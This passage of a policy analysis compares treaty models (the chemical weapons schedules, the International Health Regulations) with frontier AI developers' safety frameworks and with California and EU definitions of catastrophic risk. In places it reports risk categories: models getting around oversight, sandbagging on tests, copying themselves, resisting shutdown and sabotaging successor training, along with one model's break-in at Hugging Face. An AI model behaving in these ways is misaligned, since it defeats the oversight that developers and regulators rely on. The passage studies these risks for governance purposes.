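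The states behind the joint proposal tried to anticipate variants by describing two whole families of molecules. Kelle estimates that these families have about 300 billion possible members, even on a restricted count. Russia's versions of the same families would have covered seven molecules. Critics of the joint proposal objected that it might include substances of fairly low toxicity, and that two families might still not be enough.

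The critics were right that the new schedule had gaps. In August 2020, about ten weeks after it took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent that was not on it. The molecule combined features of several listed chemicals. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete, however long and sophisticated.

The agent was still a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion, but that did not establish who was responsible. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states formally asked Russia for clarification. Russia replied with a long set of documents that did not address their questions, and accused several of the states of misusing the convention. The convention allows a state to demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, but when Kelle wrote in 2022, the states seemed to have decided against escalating.

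### Four diseases and four questions

The International Health Regulations originally covered only a list of named diseases. The list had six diseases in 1969 and later only cholera, yellow fever and plague, according to PAHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), from the Americas office of the World Health Organization (WHO). A government that discovered a deadly new lung disease had no duty under the regulations to report it. The 2005 revision extended them to any potential "public health emergency of international concern".

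To decide what to report, governments use the flow chart in Annex 2, WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*. In its 2005 wording, it works as follows:

1. The government checks the event against four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). It must report even a single case of any of them.
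2. It assesses other events of potential international concern with four questions, even if the cause is unknown. Certain diseases, including cholera and Ebola, always go through this step.
3. The questions are whether the impact on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade.
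4. If at least two answers are "yes", the government must notify WHO. Otherwise it does not notify WHO at that stage, but reassesses when it learns more.

WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* explains that governments must report a notifiable event within 24 hours of assessing it. Suppose a hospital admits twelve people with pneumonia of unknown cause and five die. The event is serious and unexpected, so the government must report it even if no one has identified the disease.

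None of the four questions sets a numerical threshold, so two health ministries could look at the same twelve patients and disagree about whether the impact was serious. WHO has tried to reduce such disagreements with a guide, available from PAHO, that applies the questions to hypothetical cases. An AI treaty could do the same, and negotiators would probably find it easier to agree on ten worked examples than on a definition of "serious".

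The process for amending the Regulations suits a reviewer less well than the one for changing the chemical schedules, where an approved change binds every state in the treaty. The World Health Assembly adopts amendments to the Regulations, but a state can reject them, and WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) notes that the 2022 amendments do not bind the states that rejected them. With a similar right, a country that is home to a large developer could opt out of review for any new hazard that developer's model posed.

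### An AI test result in Annex 2

Suppose a Canadian government institute tests an unreleased model on a replica of an electricity grid's control system. The model breaks in on seven of ten attempts, and no earlier model has succeeded. An adapted Annex 2 might require governments to report certain results automatically, such as a model copying itself to computers outside the test. A break-in on a replica is not on that list, so the institute goes on to the four questions.

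Taken literally, the answer to the Annex 2 question "Is the impact serious?" is no, because the grid was a replica and nobody lost power. Annex 2 covers events that have already begun, whereas a test shows what might happen later. To apply to a test, the question would have to be "Could the impact be serious if someone used the model without safeguards?" The institute could answer yes, but it would be forecasting how attackers and grid operators would behave, which the test did not measure.

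The result is unusual, since no earlier model had achieved it. But developers build each frontier model to do things that earlier ones could not, so the answer would be "yes" for almost every new model. A later model that matched the result would get a "no", which is the same gap that the compact's state-of-the-art condition leaves. If "unexpected" meant that the developer had not predicted the result, a developer could avoid a "yes" by predicting the worst possible results.

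International spread is also a poor criterion for AI models. A virus spreads whether or not anyone approves, but a model stays in its data centre unless someone releases or steals it. The risk of spread is therefore low before the reviewer approves release and high afterwards, so the reviewer would be assessing a risk that depended mainly on its own decision.

The question about trade restrictions makes sense for epidemics because other countries may close their borders in panic and WHO needs to know early. Governments also restrict AI models, as the American export controls of June 2026 showed. But a refusal by the reviewer would itself be a restriction, so it would be circular to count the likelihood of a refusal as evidence of danger.

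If the questions are read literally, the Canadian result gets one clear "yes", for being unusual, and might go unreported. If they are reworded to ask what "could" happen, it gets at least three, but so would many less worrying results. A model that was unexpectedly good at writing fraudulent emails would also qualify, because it would be unusual and its effects would cross borders. Two "yes" answers out of four are a reasonable basis for a warning, since an unnecessary warning does little harm. A veto should require a "yes" on both seriousness and cross-border harm.

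### "Significant" harm and physical consequences

Neither treaty defines how much harm to another country is too much. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that advises the United Nations, addressed that question in its 2001 articles on the prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities. Governments and courts use the articles as a guide, although they are not a treaty. The articles apply to lawful activities that risk "significant transboundary harm", such as running a chemical plant beside a river that flows into another country.

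The Commission's commentary explains that "significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be "serious" or "substantial". The harm must have a real detrimental effect on something like health, property or farming in another state, and the effect must be measurable by objective standards. This threshold is sensible for a duty to consult neighbouring states but too low for a reviewer with a veto, because a small fraud against people abroad might meet it.

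The articles are more useful on unlikely disasters. They define risk to include both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm, so they cover a factory that will almost certainly poison a neighbouring country's fishery and a reactor that will probably never melt down. Unlikely disasters belong in the definition because their expected harm can be large. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100,000 people works out to an average of ten deaths a year, though in nearly every year there are none. But the articles set no minimum probability. A reviewer would need one, or at least a rule about how strong the evidence must be, because otherwise anyone could object to any model by describing a terrible enough accident.

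The hardest requirement to apply to AI is that the harm must arise through an activity's "physical consequences". The Commission wanted to exclude the effects of economic policy, such as a rise in interest rates that hurts exporters abroad. The requirement would also exclude a cyberattack that wiped bank records in another country, even if millions of people lost access to their savings. It is less clear whether it would exclude an attack that cut the power to hospitals, because patients would die but the activity itself would consist of running software.

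The limit may even exclude biological weapons made with a model's help. According to the commentary, the harm has to follow from the physical nature of the activity. Its example is a stockpile of weapons, which counts as hazardous because it might explode, but not because someone might later use the weapons in a war. A stored model is similar because it harms no one until somebody misuses it.

A treaty on AI should therefore define harm by its effects on people and essential services, whether the cause is physical or digital. Deleting the word "physical" would make the definition too broad, because it would then cover job losses and other economic effects that national governments should handle. The drafters could instead add specific kinds of digital harm, such as disruption above a stated scale that disables hospitals, power grids or payment systems.

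The articles are also weaker than two-stage approval. The state where the activity takes place must authorise it in advance, notify the states at risk and consult them. If the states can't agree, the state authorising the activity must take the others' interests into account, but it may still let the activity go ahead.

### Combining a list with a general standard

The Commission considered attaching a list of hazardous activities to its articles but decided against it. It expected any list to be incomplete and to become dated as technology changed, and it thought an activity's risk usually depended on how and where people carried it out. These reasons also apply to AI. But the Commission was writing about duties to prevent harm and to consult, and states can accept vagueness in those duties more easily than in a veto.

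A list is better for a veto because developers can know in advance what will count against them, and outsiders can check whether the reviewer kept to it. Its weakness is that it can miss unforeseen cases, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules missed the nerve agent used to poison Navalny. A general standard covers such cases, but states will argue about its meaning when the stakes are highest.

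The two treaties combine the methods differently. In the Chemical Weapons Convention, the general standard defines what is banned, and inspectors use the list to decide where to look. In the Health Regulations, the list removes discretion in the clearest cases, and the questions apply to the rest. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers both named and open-ended risks.

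The sensible approach would be to let an international reviewer refuse a model only for hazards on a list, each of which passes the five tests for a treaty entry, but delay a model under a general standard. If a model showed an unlisted ability that could cause catastrophic harm abroad, the reviewer could hold it back for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, while the member states decided whether to add the hazard to the list. If they did not add it, the delay would end.

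A 90-day delay would be pointless if adding an entry took 600 days, so the treaty would need a faster procedure than the one for chemicals. For instance, a council's decision could take effect at once and lapse after a year unless the full membership confirmed it. This would give the council more power than the OPCW's has, but the expiry date would limit that power, and those who wanted to keep the entry would have to win the membership's support.

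### Whether AI is too general to inspect

Some critics reject arms control as a model for AI altogether. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology and no ingredient as easy to control as enriched uranium. Computer chips are the nearest equivalent, but smugglers have moved them in large numbers and better algorithms can make up for a shortage. The commentary proposes building on bodies that set standards for widely used technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

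These are good reasons not to copy the nuclear treaty, but they apply less to the chemical one. Like AI, chemistry is a general-purpose technology, and many of its dangerous ingredients are cheap and common. The Chemical Weapons Convention regulates a few purposes and substances and leaves the rest of the industry largely alone. A reviewer could likewise judge whether a model helps people make weapons without judging its use in schools or banks.

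The comparison with chemistry does not hold for quantity, because AI models are much easier to reproduce than chemical weapons. Someone with one copy of a model can make a thousand copies in an afternoon, while someone with a gram of sarin needs a factory to make a tonne. There is also no reliable way to get a model file back after it has spread, whereas an inspector who finds a forbidden chemical can have it destroyed.

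Inspection is also harder when the same equipment has innocent and dangerous uses. A fermenter, for example, can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme, and the United States rejected a proposed way of checking compliance because it was worried about proprietary information (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

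Daley sees the same conflict in AI. An inspector who checks the size of a training run might also learn which data centres do national-security work. Governments then restrict access, which leaves more doubt about cheating, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which most needed inspecting.

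His remedy is to design monitoring that reveals as little as possible beyond whether a state has complied, and to let the inspected state check what information leaves the site. He also wants joint trials before governments commit to positions. He accepts that nobody has shown such monitoring would work against a hostile state.

Two-stage approval avoids part of this problem. An arms inspector has to look for what a state may be hiding, whereas a developer that wants approval has to bring its model to the reviewer and supply the evidence. If the evidence is inadequate, the reviewer can withhold approval without proving that anyone cheated. Undeclared models would still require the kind of monitoring Daley describes.

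Enforcement would remain the weak point. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021 for violating the Chemical Weapons Convention, but stricter measures failed in the UN Security Council, where Syria had the support of Russia, which has a veto (Wasil 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). A refusal by an international reviewer would likewise have little effect unless the developer's own government enforced it. For most frontier models, that government is the United States or China.

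## Google DeepMind's capability levels and the lists of other developers

Companies that build frontier models have written their own lists of dangerous capabilities, which they consult when deciding whether to release a model. Most of these lists specify what a model must be able to do to count as dangerous in more detail than the treaty proposals do. An international reviewer could borrow from them, but two governments would argue over vague wording that a company can tolerate in its own policy.

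### From a path to harm to a capability level

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies to the models of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. To derive a level, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines the level as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do so.

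Suppose, for example, that the path to harm involves a small group trying to make a known virus, and that such groups usually fail because nobody can tell them why their laboratory work has gone wrong. The ability that matters is then troubleshooting. A model that can diagnose a failed experiment might reach the level even if it could never design a new virus, because the group doesn't need a new one. Being able to recite the history of smallpox would not be enough.

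Google has levels in four domains:

- For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, a model reaches the level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".
- The cyber level has similar wording and covers high-impact attacks.
- Google calls its level for harmful manipulation exploratory, because research on the subject is at an early stage.
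- The last domain combines automated AI research with misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Google recommends a standard of protection against model theft for each critical level. For CBRN, it recommends defences against insiders and well-resourced criminals, but not the strongest defences available, because it considers the people who would gain most from such a model unlikely to be able to steal it. Google overlooks the possibility that a skilled group could steal the model and publish it, letting anyone use it.

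### Early warnings and alert thresholds

Google assesses each new frontier model against the critical levels before first releasing it outside the company. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if the version is materially more capable and the improvement could undermine the earlier finding that the risks were acceptable. It may skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as giving a few trusted testers access.

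Google's main tests are "early warning evaluations". It tries to give the model suitable tools and extra computing power, since users will do the same. It compares the results with an alert threshold, which it sets slightly below the critical level so that it has time to respond before a model reaches that level.

How far the alert threshold should be below the critical level depends on how fast models improve. Suppose a score of 100 on a biology test corresponds to the critical level, models improve by 5 points a month, and the company tests every four months. Models could then gain 20 points between tests, so the alert threshold should be no higher than 80. If progress sped up to 8 points a month, a model that scored 79 in one test could pass 100 well before the next. Google says it may test more often or move the alert thresholds if its safety buffer becomes too small.

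Crossing an alert threshold does not stop a release. Google first examines how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts if it thinks they are needed. It then prepares a response, which would usually include safeguards. If it decides the model is still far from the critical level and the risks are acceptable, it may change the alert threshold instead.

Changing an alert threshold is reasonable if a test turns out to be too easy, but being free to do so also allows a company to change the threshold after seeing the result. The framework contains no alert scores, so outsiders cannot tell when this has happened. An alert threshold would be a good trigger for international review, provided someone other than the developer had to approve any change to it.

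Google can still release a model that reaches a critical level, but it requires a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. For weapons, hacking and manipulation, it requires a safety case only before external release. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to prevent misuse by its own staff.

### What the tracked levels add

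Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked capability levels", for risks that are significant but not severe. Google has set two of them. A model that reaches either level needs an assessment of residual risk but not a full safety case.

One of the tracked levels covers CBRN attacks that would do less damage than those at the critical level. A reviewer limited to catastrophic harm could leave these attacks to national regulators, although a model reaching this level would be a sign that its successors need watching.

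The other tracked level concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it can work out relevant details of its surroundings and get around basic oversight, to the point where Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. This wording puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas under the CBRN level a weak test that finds no uplift counts in the developer's favour. "Cannot rule out" would be the safer wording for a treaty where tests are poor, but it would also hold back more models that are harmless.

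The framework has no tracked level for cyberattacks or manipulation. A model that helped criminals with moderately damaging attacks would therefore not trigger anything in it unless the model also reached the critical level.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a fuller account of how a hazard gets onto the list. The company tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

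1. The risk is plausible, meaning that someone can describe how the capability would cause severe harm.
2. It is measurable, with tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. It is severe. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. It is "net new". People could not cause the same harm, on the same scale or at the same cost, with the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI.
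5. It is instantaneous or irremediable, so that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to repair it.

Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement meet all five criteria. For each, OpenAI sets a High threshold, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, which also requires safeguards during development.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in April 2025 because it did not fit the criteria. The company argues that many of the dangers of persuasion need solutions from society as a whole. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and monitor for violations. The fifth criterion probably makes slow political damage hard to include. If a government used a model to discredit honest election officials over ten years, the damage could be severe, but there would be no single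 moment of harm and critics would have time to respond.

Requiring that a risk be measurable can keep a hazard off the list simply because nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI puts such hazards in "research categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. One of them is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use. Sandbagging could make a model's results for biology and hacking look reassuring. OpenAI's answer is to find a way of testing that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do.

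As criteria for a treaty, the five cover severity and part of independent testing, but they omit whether the harm would reach another state and whether testers could share their methods safely. An international reviewer would have to consider both, although a company has little reason to do so.

### Four lists side by side

OpenAI's list is in force but under revision. In August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said the company needed a broader approach than its current Preparedness Framework and intended to involve outside organisations. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023, though the current list of tracked hazards dates from April 2025. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to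 codify its new practices. A November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, explained its safeguards from training to release. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for new types. The third covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, such as a model that has wide access inside an AI company and could sabotage the training of its successor. The fourth covers automated research.

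The Emirati company G42 has a much shorter list. It monitors for biological threats and offensive hacking, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR. A model would reach G42's biological threshold if it helped someone with only introductory experience of biology develop a weapon.

In the table, "threshold" means that the developer's own policy requires it to act when a described level is reached. "Studies" means that the developer researches the hazard but has set no such level, and "omits" means that the policy includes neither a level nor research.

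| Hazard | Google 3.1 | OpenAI version 2 | Anthropic 3.4 | G42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Omits |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Threshold | Studies | Omits | Omits |
| Cyberattacks | Threshold | Threshold | Omits | Threshold |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Omits |
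| Model undermining human control | Tracked level | Studies | Threshold | Omits |
| Autonomous replication | Omits | Studies | Omits | Omits |
| Harmful manipulation | Exploratory threshold | Omits | Omits | Omits |

These thresholds bind the companies only as far as their own policies do. Anthropic's bind it least, because it separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. A company that leaves a hazard off its list may still address it elsewhere. Anthropic deals with other concerns through its usage policy, and OpenAI (2026) has a separate document on legal compliance.

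### Nuclear weapons and autonomous replication

Three of the four companies rank nuclear uplift below biological uplift. Google ranks the two equally because it uses one level for all CBRN weapons, which makes it hard to tell how much attention it gives to nuclear weapons. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research list in 2025, explaining that the knowledge needed to build a working bomb is classified, that fissile material is hard to obtain, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

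Nuclear risk ranks low because it is hard for a company to test for and because a bomb-maker would face many other obstacles, not because a nuclear explosion would do too little damage. An international reviewer would also struggle to test for it, since nuclear-armed states are unlikely to show weapon designs to a body that includes states without nuclear weapons.

Replication ranks below biology on all four lists and below cyber on three. The fourth, Anthropic's, has no threshold for replication or cyber. OpenAI studies a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources, but says its account of the threat is not yet mature enough for a tracked category. It also defines the risk narrowly, counting only severe harm that a model causes without using capabilities from the tracked categories. A model that broke into other companies' servers to copy itself would therefore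 probably fall under cyber, while one that rented servers with money from fraud might count as replication.

Google has no level explicitly for replication. Its stealth level covers some of the danger, and Google notes that security against theft also helps stop a model from copying itself out. But a model could be poor at deceiving its overseers and still good at running copies of itself after someone else had released it. A treaty that copied any of these lists would have no firm rule for that case.

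### What twelve companies have in common

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025. The policies most often covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Replication, persuasion and models that deceive their developers appeared in only some policies.

Developers agree much more on biological weapons and cyberattacks than on other risks. In METR's list of threats, eleven of the twelve policies include some form of biological weapon, and eleven include some form of cyberattack, if one counts the Canadian company Cohere's entry for malware. Six include automated AI research or self-improvement, and six include nuclear weapons as part of CBRN. Only Magic, an American start-up, has a separate entry for replication. Cohere and the chipmaker NVIDIA include unlawful discrimination, which an international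 reviewer would leave to national authorities.

Even this core has changed. Anthropic's policy previously covered nuclear weapons and cyber operations, but version 3.4 has no threshold for either. The companies also did not develop their lists independently. OpenAI acknowledges that it drew partly on the criteria of Meta, the owner of Facebook, and adopted reports similar to Anthropic's. It also takes feedback from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose technical reports Google cites. The similarity of the lists is therefore good evidence of what developers would accept in a treaty, but weaker evidence that these are the gravest dangers.

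The policies differ more on what happens when safeguards fall short. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve provide for updating the policy.

### How much harm is "severe"

If a model helped a terrorist group cause an outbreak that killed 5,000 people, the harm would clearly be severe by OpenAI's definition. It's impossible to say whether it would be severe by Google's, because Google never gives a number for "severe" or "significant".

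An outbreak that OpenAI would count as catastrophic might not count for Anthropic. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the gravest potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and deliberately avoids a legal definition. For new chemical and biological weapons, it has in mind events at least comparable to COVID-19, which killed millions. The same model could therefore fall within OpenAI's list but outside Anthropic's, even though both companies would say they guard against mass-casualty weapons.

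Google's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" is also ambiguous because it could refer to the average additional harm or to an increase in the chance of a severe attack. If "severe" meant 1,000 deaths, and a model raised the chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people by 1 in 1,000, the additional harm would average 100 deaths. The model would then be below the level on the first reading but above it on the second, since it makes a severe attack more likely. Colleagues at one company can agree on a meaning, but if the phrase were in a treaty, a government could choose whichever reading favoured its own developer.

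The companies also measure uplift from different starting points. OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Google uses a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic's starting point includes the best AI models of 2023. If 5 in 100 novices succeed at a task without AI, 10 with a model from 2023 and 20 with the new model, the uplift is 15 points by Google's standard and 10 by Anthropic's. Either fixed starting point is better than comparing each new model with the previous year's models, because small improvements could then add up to a large danger without any one model crossing the threshold.

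Negotiators could keep the structure of these thresholds and specify what they leave undefined. A treaty entry might say that a model reaches the threshold if the share of novices who complete a fixed set of laboratory tasks is at least 10 percentage points higher with the model than with a search engine and no AI. A safety institute would run the trial and keep the tasks secret. The treaty would still need a separate severity figure and an agreed argument for how a ten-point increase in task completion relates to deaths outside the laboratory. Google leaves that connection to its own experts and admits that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

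### Safeguards that depend on rivals

When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider which other models are already public. Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if a rival's public model is just as capable and has few safeguards. It does not apply this reasoning when it sets operating safeguards for automated AI research, though it may still compare its protection against theft with that of other developers.

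OpenAI has a similar clause. It may adjust its safeguards only if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. This is more restrictive than Fortune's summary, which said OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

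These conditions would slow a race to the bottom but might not stop one. Suppose company A's filter blocks 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, and company B then releases an equally capable model whose filter blocks 90. Anyone looking for help with a weapon will use B's model. A can therefore argue that lowering its own figure to 95 makes little difference and is still better than B's 90. Company C, which has not released a model yet, can then cite both as precedents. Each decision seems harmless compared with the previous one, but nobody has asked whether the total risk is acceptable.

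Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 because of this problem. The earlier policy promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The company now argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. If risk is high across the industry and Anthropic relies heavily on comparisons with rivals to justify going ahead, it must explain the comparison in a published report and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company.

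Opinion outside the company is mixed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't follow in practice. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right, and they suggest that no single developer can solve the problem by writing a better policy.

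An international reviewer could solve much of this problem by holding every developer in the member states to the same standard, but the problem would return with models from outside the treaty. If a company in a non-member state had already published a model that helped novices make viruses, refusing a similar one would prevent less harm. The treaty should still not let the reviewer relax its threshold automatically, since one reckless release would then lower the standard for everyone. Member states could instead vote on an exception and publish their reasons, much as Anthropic requires higher-level approval when it relies on comparisons with other developers.

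### Developers as their own judges

At all three American companies, insiders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Google leaves the decision to what it calls the appropriate governance function. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders makes recommendations, senior management decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, though in some cases the board and the trust must also approve.

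Outsiders have a limited role in this. Google may involve them where appropriate, and OpenAI works with independent testers when it thinks a model warrants testing and they are available. Anthropic goes further and promises an external review whenever a risk report covers a model that can automate AI research and the report's public version leaves out important information. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish its criticisms, but it cannot stop a release.

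Honest insiders can also be wrong. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's chief scientist said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. It is also unclear to outsiders who at OpenAI makes these judgments. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) describes a report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team the same month, which the company disputes.

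The written commitments are also loose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, found the new structure more sensible but objected that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't say how confident the company must be in its safeguards. If 90% confidence is enough, a company might release ten models and expect one to have inadequate protection. A treaty would need to state a standard of proof, even if in words rather than numbers.

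The companies can also change their rules on their own. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. That may well have been the right decision, but a regulator would hesitate to let a company double its own deadline just after missing it.

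Some of this flexibility is reasonable. Google says it cannot always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier, and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A developer could release several models in the 600 days it took to add Novichoks to the chemical weapons schedules.

Developers that can amend their rules quickly may still not have them ready in time. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. It had not published the update by 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached that level for cyber. The existing framework required only that OpenAI halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, so the company had to decide what was adequate after it already had the model. An international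 reviewer could require developers to agree the safeguards for each threshold beforehand, and treat a missing standard as a reason to withhold approval.

Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. They would decide which developers must make a case that their models are safe, and whether that case is adequate. If national regulators take on this role, Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their standards, including standards of evidence, so that they do not compete to be the most lenient.

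## Catastrophic risk in Californian and EU law, as OpenAI applies it

Companies decide what words such as "severe" mean in their own policies, but lawmakers in California and the European Union have now written definitions too. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with the law in both places. The framework combines California's definition, which contains numbers, with the European one, which does not. Treaty drafters would have a similar task, since some of the negotiating governments would already have laws to protect.

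### California's 50 people and $1 billion

California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the model must also be doing one of three things:

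- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a model coaches a chemist through making nerve gas, and the chemist releases it in a railway station, killing 12 people and seriously injuring 60. The law counts the dead and the seriously injured together, so the 72 victims are enough to meet its threshold. Now suppose a gang uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, directing the model at every step. That attack would fall outside the definition however many patients died, because people were supervising the model. This is a serious gap, since many criminals who hack with a model's help will supervise it.

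The figure of 50 is a political choice. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at 100 deaths, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government, falls in share prices, and information that the public can already get in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. The condition about the source is worth copying, because a developer then can't excuse its model's advice on weapons by showing that a competitor's model gives the same advice. It would have to point to something like a textbook or a website. Google and OpenAI, by contrast, both allow themselves to take rivals' models into account when they set safeguards.

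New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk explains that Governor Kathy Hochul approved the original bill on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. The amended text, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, but the victims can be anywhere.

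### Europe's four named risks and the search for others

The EU's AI Act regulates "systemic risk", which must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale from a model to the businesses and people that use it. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, while California's law starts at 10²⁶. A model trained with 5×10²⁵ FLOP would therefore normally come under the European rules but not the Californian ones.

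A code of practice adds detail to the Act's requirements. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as voluntary, but developers that sign it can show they comply with the Act by following it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

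Signatories must also look for risks that the code doesn't name. The procedure, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has three steps:

1. The developer lists risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
2. It examines the nature and sources of each risk, including how quickly the harm could develop, whether anyone could reverse it, and what the model can do.
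3. It decides which of these risks are systemic.

Suppose several banks use the same model to trade government bonds, and a fault makes it sell all the bonds at once. The developer could list this as a risk to society as a whole, since economic security is one of the code's examples. The sale would affect the Union market, and its effects would spread through every bank using the model. But simpler trading programs can also cause a panic, so the developer might argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced AI and drop it. The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, would receive a description of the developer's reasoning and could challenge it.

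This search is a good way to find hazards that a list has missed, but it covers far too much to be the basis for a veto. Its examples include privacy, discrimination and animal welfare. An international reviewer could require developers to run the search and publish the results without having the power to refuse a model over every hazard they found.

### How OpenAI combines the definitions

OpenAI uses "systemic risk" to mean both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks. It takes its severity figures from California and its four risk categories from the EU. Its cyber category is broader than California's definition because it also includes attacks that people direct. OpenAI classifies murder, assault, extortion and theft by a model acting autonomously as loss of control.

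In another respect the wording is narrower. OpenAI refers to more than 50 "fatalities", so the attack on the railway station, with 12 dead and 60 injured, would not reach the figure. This is probably loose drafting, since the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) uses the same shorthand. OpenAI also gives the figures as examples of severe harm, not a complete definition. The difference shows how easily a summary can change a definition, although the statute still applies in full.

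For three of the four categories, OpenAI sets tiers of capability:

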